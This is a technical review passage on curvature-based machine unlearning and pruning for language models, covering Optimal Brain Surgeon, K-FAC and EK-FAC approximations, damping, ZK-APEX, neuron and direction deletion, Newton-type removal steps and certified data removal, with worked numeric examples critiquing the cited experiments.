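Each step of this Woodbury recursion updates the inverse exactly for the addition of one more gradient product, divided by $m$. The method avoids explicit matrix inversion, which Kurtic and colleagues found slow and numerically delicate. It can also discard each gradient after use. Storing all 1,024 gradients for the example matrix would take 275 GB.

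The inverse of a block-diagonal matrix has the same block structure. Column $q$ of the inverse, which holds the compensation for deleting weight $q$, is therefore zero outside the block that contains $q$. With blocks of 50, at most 49 of the other weights can be adjusted to compensate for a deletion, out of 67 million in the weight matrix. Weights in a block with no deletions don't change, and if the mask deletes a whole block, no weights are left to compensate for it.

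Block boundaries also affect the choice of mask. In the previous section's three-weight example, deleting one of the two near substitutes increased the loss by only 0.19. If a block boundary separates them, each has a score of 1, so the method deletes the third weight instead, which increases the loss by 0.5.

Even so, Kurtic and colleagues got their best results on BERT with $B=50$ and $m=1024$. They also tried a method that keeps the full matrix implicitly, but it needed many more gradients to be accurate. This is probably because each gradient contributes curvature along only one direction, so $m$ gradients give a matrix of rank at most $m$. For a block of 50 weights, 1,024 gradients can determine the curvature in every direction. For the full example matrix, they cover at most 1,024 of 67 million directions, and the estimated curvature in all the others is exactly the damping, $\lambda$.

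Two weights and one gradient are enough to show the effect. Let $g=(1,1)$, let the first weight equal 1, and set $\lambda=0.1$. Then

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&1\\1&1.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.24&-4.76\\-4.76&5.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the first weight raises the second by 0.91, and the predicted increase in loss is 0.095. With $\lambda=0.01$, the second weight rises by 0.99 and the predicted increase falls to 0.00995. The data are the same in both cases, so the predicted increase comes almost entirely from $\lambda$. The gradient contains no information about the effect of lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount, and the method predicts that this change will barely increase the loss.

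For a language model, compensation will therefore favour directions in which the sample happened to show no curvature. Some of these may be truly flat, but others may matter for retained behaviour that the sample left out, and the predicted increase in loss doesn't distinguish between them. Raising $\lambda$ limits the risk by penalising every adjustment more heavily. When $\lambda$ is very large, however, $F$ is close to a multiple of the identity, and the method simply deletes the smallest weights.

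### K-FAC and its eigenvalue correction

K-FAC is a way to connect all the weights in a matrix without storing an entry for each pair. Suppose the matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output $s=Wa$. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $u_i a_j$, where $u$ is the gradient with respect to $s$. Each entry of the Fisher matrix is an average of four factors, and K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent:

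$$\mathbb{E}[u_i u_k\,a_j a_l]\approx\mathbb{E}[u_i u_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

The Fisher matrix for the layer becomes the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, with $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}]$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so inverting a matrix with 67 million rows reduces to inverting one with 4,096 rows and one with 16,384. McKinney and colleagues also ignore curvature between different weight matrices, so their method cannot adjust one matrix to compensate for deletions in another.

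Substituting this inverse into the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula gives the change that deletes the weight $W_{ij}$:

$$\delta W=-\frac{W_{ij}}{[S^{-1}]_{ii}\,[A^{-1}]_{jj}}\;S^{-1}e_i\,e_j^{\top}A^{-1}.$$

This can adjust every weight in the matrix, and it needs about a twelfth of the memory that blocks of 50 need. If $S$ is the identity, only row $i$ changes, as in the layer-by-layer update of Optimal Brain Compression and SparseGPT. The LLM Surgeon keeps both factors.

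K-FAC also avoids the limit on rank. The rank of $A\otimes S$ is the product of the two factors' ranks, so 1,024 tokens can give a matrix of rank about a million. But most of that curvature comes from assuming that $a$ and $u$ are independent, which can be wrong. For example, suppose a matrix has a single weight. On half the tokens, $a=2$, and $u=0$ because the model gives the next token a probability of 1. On the other half, $a=0$ and $u=1$. The true curvature $\mathbb{E}[u^2a^2]$ is zero, because either $a$ or $u$ is zero on every token, but K-FAC estimates it as $\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]=2\times 0.5=1$.

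Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, corrects part of this error with another pass over the data. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$, the directions that K-FAC treats as uncorrelated, but replaces K-FAC's eigenvalues with the average squared gradient measured along each direction. In the single-weight example, this recovers the true value of zero. In a real weight matrix, the directions may still be wrong because they come from the independence assumption. The correction requires storing one extra number per weight.

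When weight matrices keep the same proportions as they grow, the memory needed for either version grows linearly with the number of weights, and computation grows slightly faster. McKinney and colleagues timed EK-FAC on models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights and found that running time grew roughly linearly with the number of weights. They cite earlier work that applied it to a model with 52 billion weights.

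### Damping depends on the scale of the weights

Damping adds the same $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so its effect depends on the scale of the weights. That scale is partly arbitrary. An attention head, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens to use, multiplies a query by a key, so doubling its query weights and halving its key weights leaves every output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that such rescaling can still change gradient-based rankings and pruning masks.

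Without damping, the Optimal Brain Surgeon score is immune to this. Let a diagonal matrix $C$ rescale the weights to $w'=Cw$ without changing what the model computes. The Hessian becomes $H'=C^{-1}HC^{-1}$, so $[H'^{-1}]_{qq}=c_q^2[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The squared weight also grows by $c_q^2$, and the two factors cancel in the score. With damping they no longer cancel:

$$H'+\lambda I=C^{-1}\big(H+\lambda C^2\big)C^{-1}.$$

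Rescaling a weight by $c$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying its damping by $c^2$. For example, suppose two weights both equal 1 and have curvatures of 1.0 and 1.2, with no off-diagonal entries and $\lambda=0.1$. Their scores are 0.55 and 0.65, so the method deletes the first. If we double the first weight and halve the weight it multiplies, the first weight's curvature falls to 0.25 and its score rises to 0.70. The method now deletes the second weight, although the model's outputs are the same.

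The effect may be small in models as released. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weights, equivalent to multiplying the damping by 0.70 to 1.16. Compressing a model first can cause larger changes, since some quantization methods deliberately move scale from one matrix to another. In Kim's most extreme case, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but pruning 22 attention heads left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%. Kim ranked the heads by the size of the raw gradient, which is much more sensitive to scale than a damped Optimal Brain Surgeon score.

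Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed fraction of each matrix's average curvature corrects for differences in scale between matrices, but not between heads within a matrix. The absolute size of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret. McKinney and colleagues used values from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-8}$ in different experiments.

### How much the estimate matters

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested whether a diagonal empirical Fisher can predict a change in loss in *In-Cell Learning* (2026). Their method writes new facts into models whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. To see how much such changes raise the loss, they shifted the weights at random within these ranges and compared the measured rise with the quadratic prediction. They estimated the Fisher diagonal from about 49,000 tokens of encyclopedia text.

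In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the prediction was too low by a factor of 196 to 383, depending on the size of the moves. At the smallest size tested, noise swamped the measurement. In a model with 4 billion weights, the prediction was too low by a factor of 278. The missing off-diagonal entries can't explain this, because they cancel on average when the moves are independent and have a mean of zero. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the empirical Fisher is a poor measure of the curvature or the moves were too large for a quadratic approximation.

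The results for the larger model favour the first explanation. Its loss grew roughly as the 1.7th to 1.9th power of the perturbation size, close to the square expected of a quadratic, but the predicted increase was still hundreds of times too low. However, this evidence comes from a single random perturbation at each size.

The way they computed the diagonal could account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues squared gradients that they had already averaged over 1,024 tokens, whereas the Fisher diagonal averages the squares of the individual gradients. Positive and negative gradients cancel when averaged first. If the $T$ token gradients $g_t$ for a weight are uncorrelated and average zero,

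$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)^{2}\Big]=\frac1T\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2\Big].$$

With $T=1024$ this makes the estimate 1,024 times too small, which is more than the entire gap, though the actual bias is probably smaller because gradients from real text are somewhat correlated. The same mistake is easy to make in Optimal Brain Surgeon. If it shrinks every entry of the curvature estimate equally, the mask and compensation stay the same without damping, but with a fixed $\lambda$ the damping becomes hundreds of times stronger relative to the curvature.

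McKinney and colleagues compared the structures on an unlearning task. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model, fine-tuned on questions about invented authors, with 10% of the authors as the forget set. Their method, K-FADE, multiplies the forget-set gradient by an inverse curvature matrix and takes a step in the resulting direction. They took one step each with a diagonal matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC, and the identity, a baseline with no curvature information. For a range of step sizes, they measured how closely the edited model's answers about the forgotten authors matched those of a retrained reference model, and how far its outputs on the retain set had moved.

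K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both far outperformed the diagonal. The diagonal eventually came close to the retrained reference on the forget set, but only with much more damage elsewhere. K-FAC used $\lambda=10^{-8}$ and the other runs used $10^{-10}$, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the approximation's structure. EK-FAC was less sensitive to the choice of damping. Fitting EK-FAC to the retain and forget sets together, rather than to the retain set alone, generally made the edit less specific. This agrees with the two-weight example in the previous section, where adding the forget Hessian made the trade-off worse.

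This is good evidence that interactions between weights matter for unlearning in a language model, but indirect evidence about Optimal Brain Surgeon, because K-FADE deletes no weights and the experiment doesn't test whether a better matrix leads to a better mask. The case for K-FAC over a diagonal approximation is arguably stronger for Optimal Brain Surgeon, since a diagonal approximation provides no compensation.

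Fitting the full EK-FAC matrix took about as long as retraining Phi-1.5 on the fine-tuning data, which would make the edit pointless for a single request of this size. K-FAC was faster, as was EK-FAC fitted to fewer examples, though with slightly more side effects on the retain set. A developer can save the matrix and reuse it for later requests, as long as the weights stay close to the ones used to compute it.

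## Deleting weights tied to the forget set and compensating the rest

Given an estimate of the curvature, Optimal Brain Surgeon can compensate for any mask (the set of weights to delete). For unlearning, a developer still has to choose the mask, and the usual pruning rule doesn't help because it picks the weights that matter least. ZK-APEX, which Maheri and colleagues presented at the MLSys 2026 conference, instead deletes the weights that matter most to the forget set.

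### The ZK-APEX procedure

The provider holds the base model and the forget set. The user holds a copy of the model, fine-tuned on personal data that the provider never sees. This personal data serves as the retain set.

The provider first scores each weight by how much the forget loss should rise if that weight alone went to zero. For a weight $w_i$, the second-order expansion gives

$$S_i=-g_{f,i}\,w_i+\tfrac12\,[C_f]_{ii}\,w_i^2 .$$

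Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget loss and $C_f$ is a damped diagonal estimate of its curvature. If the gradient is zero, this is the Optimal Brain Damage score computed on the forget set, but the method deletes the weights with the highest scores instead of the lowest.

The provider then chooses a number $k$ and puts the $k$ highest-scoring weights in the mask. Maheri and colleagues select these weights only from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and not from the attention heads. The provider computes the mask on the base model, before personalisation, and sends the same mask to every user.

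The user estimates the curvature of the loss on the personal data with a block-wise empirical Fisher matrix $F_p$, computed from about 1,000 examples. Adding damping gives $C_p=F_p+\lambda I$. The group formula, with $C_p$ as the Hessian, then gives a single change $\delta$ that zeroes the masked weights and adjusts the others. The cryptographic proof mentioned earlier certifies these steps but does not show that the influence of the forget set is gone.

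One formula in the paper contradicts the rest. It gives the final weights as

$$(1-m)\odot w+\delta,$$

where $m$ is 1 for each masked weight and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term already sets the masked weights to zero, and $\delta$ then subtracts them again, so each one ends up at minus its original value. In the earlier two-weight example, with weights $(1,2)$ and $\delta=(-1,+1)$, this formula gives $(-1,3)$ instead of $(0,3)$, and the retain loss rises by 2.5 instead of 0.5. The paper's step-by-step algorithm correctly computes $w+\delta$. The proof also requires the masked weights to be zero, so a model built from the printed formula would fail verification. It is probably a slip in notation, but anyone reimplementing the method should follow the algorithm.

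More seriously, the scoring rule ignores the data the developer wants to protect. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and don't interact. The first has a curvature of 3 on both the forget set and the retain set. The second has a curvature of 2 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set. ZK-APEX deletes the first, which raises both losses by 1.5. Deleting the second would raise the forget loss by 1 and the retain loss by only 0.05.

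As in pruning, adding up individual scores also ignores interactions between the weights in the mask. With the forget Hessian $H_A$ from the earlier example, weights of 1 and 2 score 1.5 and 4, for a total of 5.5, but deleting both raises the forget loss by 9.5. If the second weight is −2, the scores stay the same, but deleting both raises the loss by only 1.5.

### Unlearning Scala code in a small language model

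The direct evidence for Optimal Brain Surgeon unlearning in a language model comes from one experiment on OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. Maheri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on code in Scala, C, C++ and Java, then personalised it on Rust. Both times they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank correction to them. The forget set was a random 4.8% of the Scala training examples, or 1.2% of all the training data. They give the size of the mask as 4% of the feed-forward weights in the text but 2% in the results.

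| Model | Accuracy on personal data (Rust) | Accuracy on forget set (Scala) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.4% | 65.3% |
| Mask alone | 71.6% | 61.9% |
| Mask and compensation | 75.6% | 61.8% |
| Retrained reference | 77.3% | 61.5% |

Compensation recovers 4.0 of the 5.8 points lost on Rust through masking, and accuracy on the forget set barely changes. The edited model is within 0.3 points of the retrained reference on the forget set but still 1.7 points worse on Rust. However, compensation also lowers perplexity on the forget set from 10.85 to 10.62, which reduces the average loss per token by about 0.02 and makes the code that the model should forget slightly more probable again.

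These results could also come from a mask that damages the model's coding ability in general, rather than one that targets the forget set. Without compensation, the mask cuts accuracy by 5.8 points on Rust and by only 3.4 points on the Scala examples it was chosen to remove. If the damage is general, compensation computed on Rust would repair Rust and leave Scala damaged.

The two explanations predict different results on the other 95.2% of the Scala examples. The retrained reference was still trained on those examples, so its accuracy on them should be about the same as the original model's. If the edited model does noticeably worse on them, it has lost some of its Scala ability along with any influence of the forget set. Maheri and colleagues measure accuracy on the forget set and the personal data, which can't distinguish the two explanations. Building the mask from a different random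 sample of Scala code would also be a useful control. If accuracy on the original forget set fell just as far, the edit would not be specific to those examples.

### A vision transformer with a puzzling reference

The larger experiment used ViT-B/16, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Maheri and colleagues then fine-tuned all its weights on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. The forget set was 33,600 photographs, 2.6% of the pretraining data.

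Masking 4% of the feed-forward weights cut accuracy on the drawings from 81.0% to 74.3%, according to the main results table, although the paper's text gives the drop as 3.4%. With compensation, accuracy on the drawings came within 0.12% of the retrained reference's, in relative terms. Accuracy on the forget set was 89.5% before unlearning, 50.1% for the reference, and about 50.2% for the edited model, which was 0.20% above the reference in relative terms.

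Maheri and colleagues repeated the test with AdaptFormer, which freezes the base model and trains small added modules. The results were similar.

| Model | Accuracy on personal data (drawings) | Accuracy on forget set (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Mask alone | 77.9% | 54.8% |
| Mask and compensation | 81.4% | 54.7% |
| Retrained reference | 82.3% | 54.7% |

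The match with the reference model is very close, but the reference model's own result is hard to explain. If the forget set is a random 2.6% of the photographs, the reference model trained on the other 97.4%. It should classify the forgotten photographs about as well as the original model classifies images it hasn't seen.

The membership test estimates that accuracy. A membership-inference attack predicts whether an example was in the training data. Here it uses the model's loss on the example, which tends to be lower if the model trained on it. The attack's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen training example has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 50% means the attack does no better than guessing, and 100% means it separates the two groups perfectly.

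Before unlearning, the AUC was only 54%, so the original model's losses were nearly the same on the forget set and on unseen photographs. A crude attack makes it possible to convert this into an accuracy. Suppose the attacker looks only at whether the model classifies each image correctly. If the model gets 89.5% of the forget set right and a share $q$ of unseen images right, the AUC is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.895-q).$$

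With $q=0.501$, this crude attack would reach 70%. The loss carries more information than correctness alone, so an attack based on it should normally do at least as well. An AUC of 54% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.815, so the retrained reference should classify about four in five of the forgotten photographs correctly, not half.

Personalisation can't easily explain the gap. Fine-tuning on drawings could make a model worse at photographs, but the original model went through the same fine-tuning and still scored 89.5%. The gap is also about as large with AdaptFormer, which leaves the base model unchanged. Poor training of the reference doesn't easily explain it either, because the reference does almost as well as the original on the drawings.

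Maheri and colleagues state that they drew this forget set uniformly at random, though in one place they describe their aim as removing class information. A forget set concentrated in a few classes would fit the numbers better. If it contained all the photographs of about 26 classes, the retrained base model would never have seen those classes and would have to recognise them from the drawings it learned later, which would make an accuracy of 50% believable.

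If the forget set was random and a properly retrained model would score about 80%, then an edit that brings accuracy down to 50% overshoots by about 30 points. The membership test can't confirm the removal either, because its score started only four points above chance and had little room to improve. Maheri and colleagues treat a lower AUC as better, but an AUC far below 50% would also expose the forget set, since the attacker could reverse the guesses.

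They also varied the size of the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set stayed close to the reference's when the set was up to 10% of the training data. At 20%, the forgetting was noticeably weaker, which they attribute to keeping the mask at 4%. Accuracy on the drawings stayed within 1% of the reference throughout. But the reference's accuracy on a random forget set should depend only weakly on the set's size, so a fixed mask could also match it over a wide range of sizes by making the model worse at photographs in general. Accuracy on the retained photographs would show whether this happened, as it would for Scala.

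The edited model was just as close to the reference when the forget set was deliberately concentrated in particular classes. With 600 photographs from one class, it matched the reference's forget accuracy and scored 0.37% higher on the drawings. With 600 from each of eight classes, it scored 0.25% higher on the forget set and 0.12% higher on the drawings. Maheri and colleagues retuned the compensation settings for these tests but kept the same masking rule.

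They report that larger Fisher blocks made the curvature more stable and that moderate damping worked best. These comparisons average the five best runs, so they show what careful tuning can achieve but little about how badly poor settings would do.

### Whether compensation can undo the forgetting

In the earlier two-weight example, compensation undid two thirds of the forgetting when the forget and retain sets had similar curvature. Maheri and colleagues argue that this effect is limited in practice and derive a bound on it.

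Let $a$ be the original values of the masked weights and $c$ the compensation applied to the surviving ones. In the quadratic model, the forget loss changes by

$$\Delta L_F=S_{\text{mask}}+b^{\top}c+\tfrac12\,c^{\top}H_{CC}\,c,\qquad b=g_C-H_{CM}\,a .$$

$S_{\text{mask}}$ is the rise from deletion alone. $H_{CC}$ is the part of the forget Hessian for the surviving weights, $g_C$ is their gradient, and $H_{CM}$ is the cross-curvature between the surviving and masked weights. Compensation undoes forgetting when the last two terms have a negative sum.

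Maheri and colleagues replace $H_{CC}$ with $Q=H_{CC}+\lambda I$ and complete the square. They conclude that compensation can lower the forget loss by at most

$$\tfrac12\,b^{\top}Q^{-1}b\;\le\;\frac{\big(\|g_C\|+\|H_{CM}\|\,\|a\|\big)^2}{2\,\mu_{\min}(Q)},$$

where $\mu_{\min}(Q)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$.

Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian of the forget loss is a mistake, because that loss depends on the model and the data and contains no damping. The resulting bound applies to a different function, which exceeds the forget loss by $\tfrac12\lambda\|c\|^2$. Damping belongs in $C_p$, the matrix used to compute the compensation, where it makes the adjustment smaller.

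The two-weight example violates the bound. With the forget Hessian $H_A$, and with $\lambda=1$ in both the compensation and the bound, deleting the first weight gives a compensation of $+0.5$. Since $b=-2$ and $H_{CC}=2$, this compensation changes the forget loss by $-2\times0.5+\tfrac12\times2\times0.5^2=-0.75$. That reduction exceeds the bound's maximum of $\tfrac12\times 2^2/3\approx0.67$.

Adding $\tfrac12\lambda\|c\|^2$ to the permitted reduction corrects the bound, but it can still be too loose to be useful. A large model has many directions in which the forget loss is almost flat, so the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ may be little more than $\lambda$. If $\|b\|$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is $10^{-4}$, the first inequality's worst case is a reduction of 50, while guessing uniformly among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 11. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the worst-case reduction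 but increases the correction term for any given compensation.

The argument therefore depends on the cross-curvature being small, which Maheri and colleagues don't measure. They expect it to be small because the forget Hessian is nearly block-diagonal across layers and attention heads. But the mask deletes individual weights scattered through each feed-forward matrix, so the same layer contains both masked and surviving weights, and these can be strongly linked even if the Hessian has no links between layers. Compensation also works only where the personal data produces strong links between masked and surviving weights, while the bound needs those links to be weak on the forget set, so the argument needs evidence that the two datasets use the weights differently.

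The experiments support the conclusion better than the derivation does. Compensation lowered the forget loss by about 0.02 per token in OPT-125M and left forget accuracy almost unchanged in both models. A developer who has both the model and the forget set can check this by measuring the forget loss before and after compensation. In the ZK-APEX setting, neither party can do this, because the provider doesn't have the personalised weights and the user doesn't have the forget set.

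Maheri and colleagues suggest extending the method by restricting the compensation to directions that don't affect the forget set. Requiring $b^{\top}c=0$, for example, removes the linear term. When the two datasets share the same weights, this restriction limits the compensation, and in the two-weight example it leaves none. The provider would also have to send the user information about the forget directions, which could reveal something about the forgotten data.

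### Pruning neurons without compensation

Deleting parts of a language model to make it forget is older than ZK-APEX. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole neurons and left the remaining weights alone. Their score for a neuron $n$ is a ratio,

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n)+\epsilon},$$

where $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This needs no gradients or curvature and, unlike the ZK-APEX score, it spares neurons that the retain set also uses heavily. They deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, partly because other parts of a model can take over the work of a deleted one.

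The main test removed the ability to write code while keeping general text prediction. In the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, deleting weights reduced accuracy by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text. At another point on the trade-off curve, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. Since the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the forget loss rose six times as much as the retain loss. These results came without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions.

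This was an easier target than a random sample of Scala files. Some neurons respond mainly to code, but any neuron that responds to one Scala file probably responds to most others. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. They also define unlearning as removing an ability, so they had no retrained reference model to match.

Maheri and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prune only feed-forward layers. Its results support that choice for OPT but not for every model. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 points when pruning feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when pruning attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 points for feed-forward neurons and 46.6 for attention neurons.

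### Deleting directions instead of weights

A weight is an arbitrary unit to delete if the model stores information in combinations of weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, delete such combinations instead, using the eigenvectors of K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, let $p_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the output-gradient factor $S$, and $q_j$ and $\alpha_j$ those of the input factor $A$. Then

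$$W=\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\,p_i q_j^{\top},\qquad k_{ij}=p_i^{\top}W q_j,$$

and K-FAC assigns each component $p_iq_j^{\top}$ a curvature of $\sigma_i\alpha_j$. The method keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, then sets the other coefficients to zero.

The K-FAC matrix is diagonal in this basis, so Optimal Brain Surgeon would not adjust the remaining coefficients after these deletions. Its predicted increase in loss for each deletion would be $\tfrac12\sigma_i\alpha_j k_{ij}^2$. Merullo and colleagues rank components by curvature alone, so they may delete a large coefficient in a fairly flat direction even when deleting a small coefficient in a steeper direction would increase the loss less.

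They rank components this way because they expect memorised text to add little to the average curvature. Each memorised passage is sensitive to changes in a few directions, and those directions differ from passage to passage. Mechanisms that most texts use add to the average every time. Deleting the flattest components should therefore remove recitation and spare general ability.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, using labels sampled from the model, and edited the feed-forward layers in three of its blocks. They tested recitation by giving the model the start of a memorised passage and checking whether it continued word for word. They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to delete. The other method drops the smallest singular components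 of the weight matrices and needs no curvature estimate.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Dropping singular components works about as well as the K-FAC edit in this model, so the curvature estimate adds little. It helped more in a version with 1 billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotes remained after the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6% after dropping singular components.

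BalancedSubnet trained on memorised passages but not on the quotes. Merullo and colleagues count the sharper fall in recitation of the quotes under their own method, the K-FAC edit, as a strength. It is a strength if the aim is to stop recitation in general, but a defect for a deletion request, because a model retrained without the disputed passages would still know the quotes. BalancedSubnet stays closer to that model's behaviour on them. The K-FAC edit has no forget set apart from the memorised passages used to choose which layers to edit, so it can't target one person's data or one publisher's articles.

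They also tested an image classifier that had memorised random labels for 10% of its training photographs. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these photographs their false label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a model trained only on correct labels. This is stronger evidence of removal than a fall in recitation, because the edited model's predictions move towards those of a model trained without the false labels. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed anything from the language models, and they expect memorised text to resurface after further training.

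The flat components also supported abilities that a developer would want to keep. After the edit, the language model retained 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions asked without a source text and 66–74% on mathematics. Accuracy on one rare type of fact, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

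Optimal Brain Surgeon could cause similar damage, because its compensation moves the weights mostly along the same flat directions. The harm may be small, since compensation usually moves the weights much less than deleting every flat component does, but a developer would have to test rare facts and arithmetic separately.

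## Removing an influence with a Newton-type step

The edits in the previous section delete single weights, whole neurons or flat directions from the network. A Newton-type step instead estimates what the weights would have been if the model had been trained without the forget set, and moves them to those values.

### Deriving the step

Let $L_R$ and $L_F$ be the losses on the retain set and the forget set, each summed over its examples. Training minimises $L_R+L_F$, so at the minimum the two gradients cancel:

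$$\nabla L_R(w)=-\nabla L_F(w).$$

The forget set pulls the weights one way and the retain set pulls equally hard the other way. Retraining without the forget set would minimise $L_R$ alone. Newton's method approaches that minimum by subtracting the inverse Hessian times the gradient:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-H_R^{-1}\nabla L_R(w)=w+H_R^{-1}\nabla L_F(w).$$

If $L_R$ is quadratic, its gradient after a change $\delta$ is exactly $\nabla L_R(w)+H_R\delta$. This step makes that gradient zero, so one step gives the same weights as retraining.

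For example, suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. After training on 1, 2 and 9, the weight settles at their mean, 4. To remove the 9, we divide the gradient of its loss, $4-9=-5$, by the curvature of the retain loss, which is 2, and add the result to the weight. The weight moves by −2.5 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. Dividing by 3, the curvature of the loss on all three numbers, would have moved it only to 2.33.

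The formula assumes that training has converged. If training had stopped at 3.5, the forget gradient would be −5.5 and the step would end at 0.75. Using the retain gradient directly would still give 1.5, but this doesn't solve the problem for a language model. When training is unfinished, the retain gradient also includes what the model has yet to learn from the retain set. The step would then remove the forget set's influence but also continue training, even though a retrained reference would have stopped early too.

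The data also determine how far to move. With losses averaged over $n_F$ forget examples and $n_R$ retain examples, the step is

$$\delta=\frac{n_F}{n_R}\,\bar H_R^{-1}\,\bar g_F .$$

To remove a tenth of the data, a developer would multiply by one ninth. The formula leaves no free choice of step size.

### How the step differs from Optimal Brain Surgeon

The Newton step and Optimal Brain Surgeon both multiply the inverse curvature of the retain loss by a vector. The Newton step uses the forget gradient. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses a vector that is zero outside the mask, with the masked entries chosen so that the masked weights end at exactly zero. The Newton step therefore depends directly on the data whose influence it removes, whereas the forget set affects the Optimal Brain Surgeon update only through the choice of mask.

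In the earlier two-weight network with $w=(1,2)$, deleting the first weight is the same as taking a Newton step with a forget gradient of $(-1,0)$. If the real forget gradient is $(-0.2,0)$, retraining would move the weights only to $(0.8,2.2)$. Optimal Brain Surgeon moves them five times as far, to $(0,3)$, and the retain loss ends 0.32 above its minimum. If the forget gradient is $(0,-0.5)$, retraining would move the weights to $(1.5,1)$, which no deletion can produce because neither weight is zero.

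The two methods also make incompatible assumptions about the retain gradient. Optimal Brain Surgeon assumes it is zero. At a minimum of the full training loss, the forget gradient would then also be zero, and so would the Newton step.

Deletion is correct when only the forget set uses a weight and training includes weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ that pulls unused weights towards zero, because retraining would leave that weight at zero. Suppose the model gives one memorised token a probability of 0.99, and this probability depends on a single weight through its logit. The weight is about 4.6 and the forget gradient is −0.01, so $\lambda$ must be about 0.0022 for the training loss to be at its minimum. The Newton step divides the forget gradient by $\lambda$ and correctly moves the weight by −4.6, to zero.

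But this result is fragile. Adding another 0.0022 of damping halves the step and leaves the token's probability at 0.91. A gradient error of 0.01, left by training that had not quite converged, would shift the result by 4.6. A language model predicts memorised text almost perfectly, so its forget gradient on that text is small, and the size of the edit depends on curvature that the developer can barely measure.

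The two approaches can also be combined. Bao and colleagues apply the Newton step only to selected attention heads and filters, so their mask marks the weights that may change instead of the weights to delete. They tested it on BERT, fine-tuned to answer questions about passages, with 128 examples to forget. The retrained reference had an F1 score (an accuracy measure, here out of 100) of 73.8 on the forget set and 98.7 on the retain set. The full Newton step scored 78.0 and 93.7, and the restricted step scored 77.4 and 93.9. Both steps therefore produced less forgetting than retraining and scored about five points lower on the retain set. Restricting the step changed each score by less than one point.

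### What a certificate requires

After an example is removed, a model's weights can be very close to those of a model trained without it and still reveal that it was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a regression in which each training example has its own weight. If the model is trained without an example, that example's weight is exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero value shows that the example was used.

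They therefore define certified removal by comparing probabilities. Let $A$ be a randomised training procedure, $D$ the training data, $x$ the example to remove, and $M$ the removal procedure. For every dataset, every example and every set $T$ of possible models, they require

$$e^{-\epsilon}\le\frac{P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)}{P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)}\le e^{\epsilon}.$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives exact unlearning. With $\epsilon=1$, any outcome can be up to 2.7 times as likely under unlearning as under retraining without the removed data, or the reverse. A looser version also allows this limit to fail with a small probability $\delta$.

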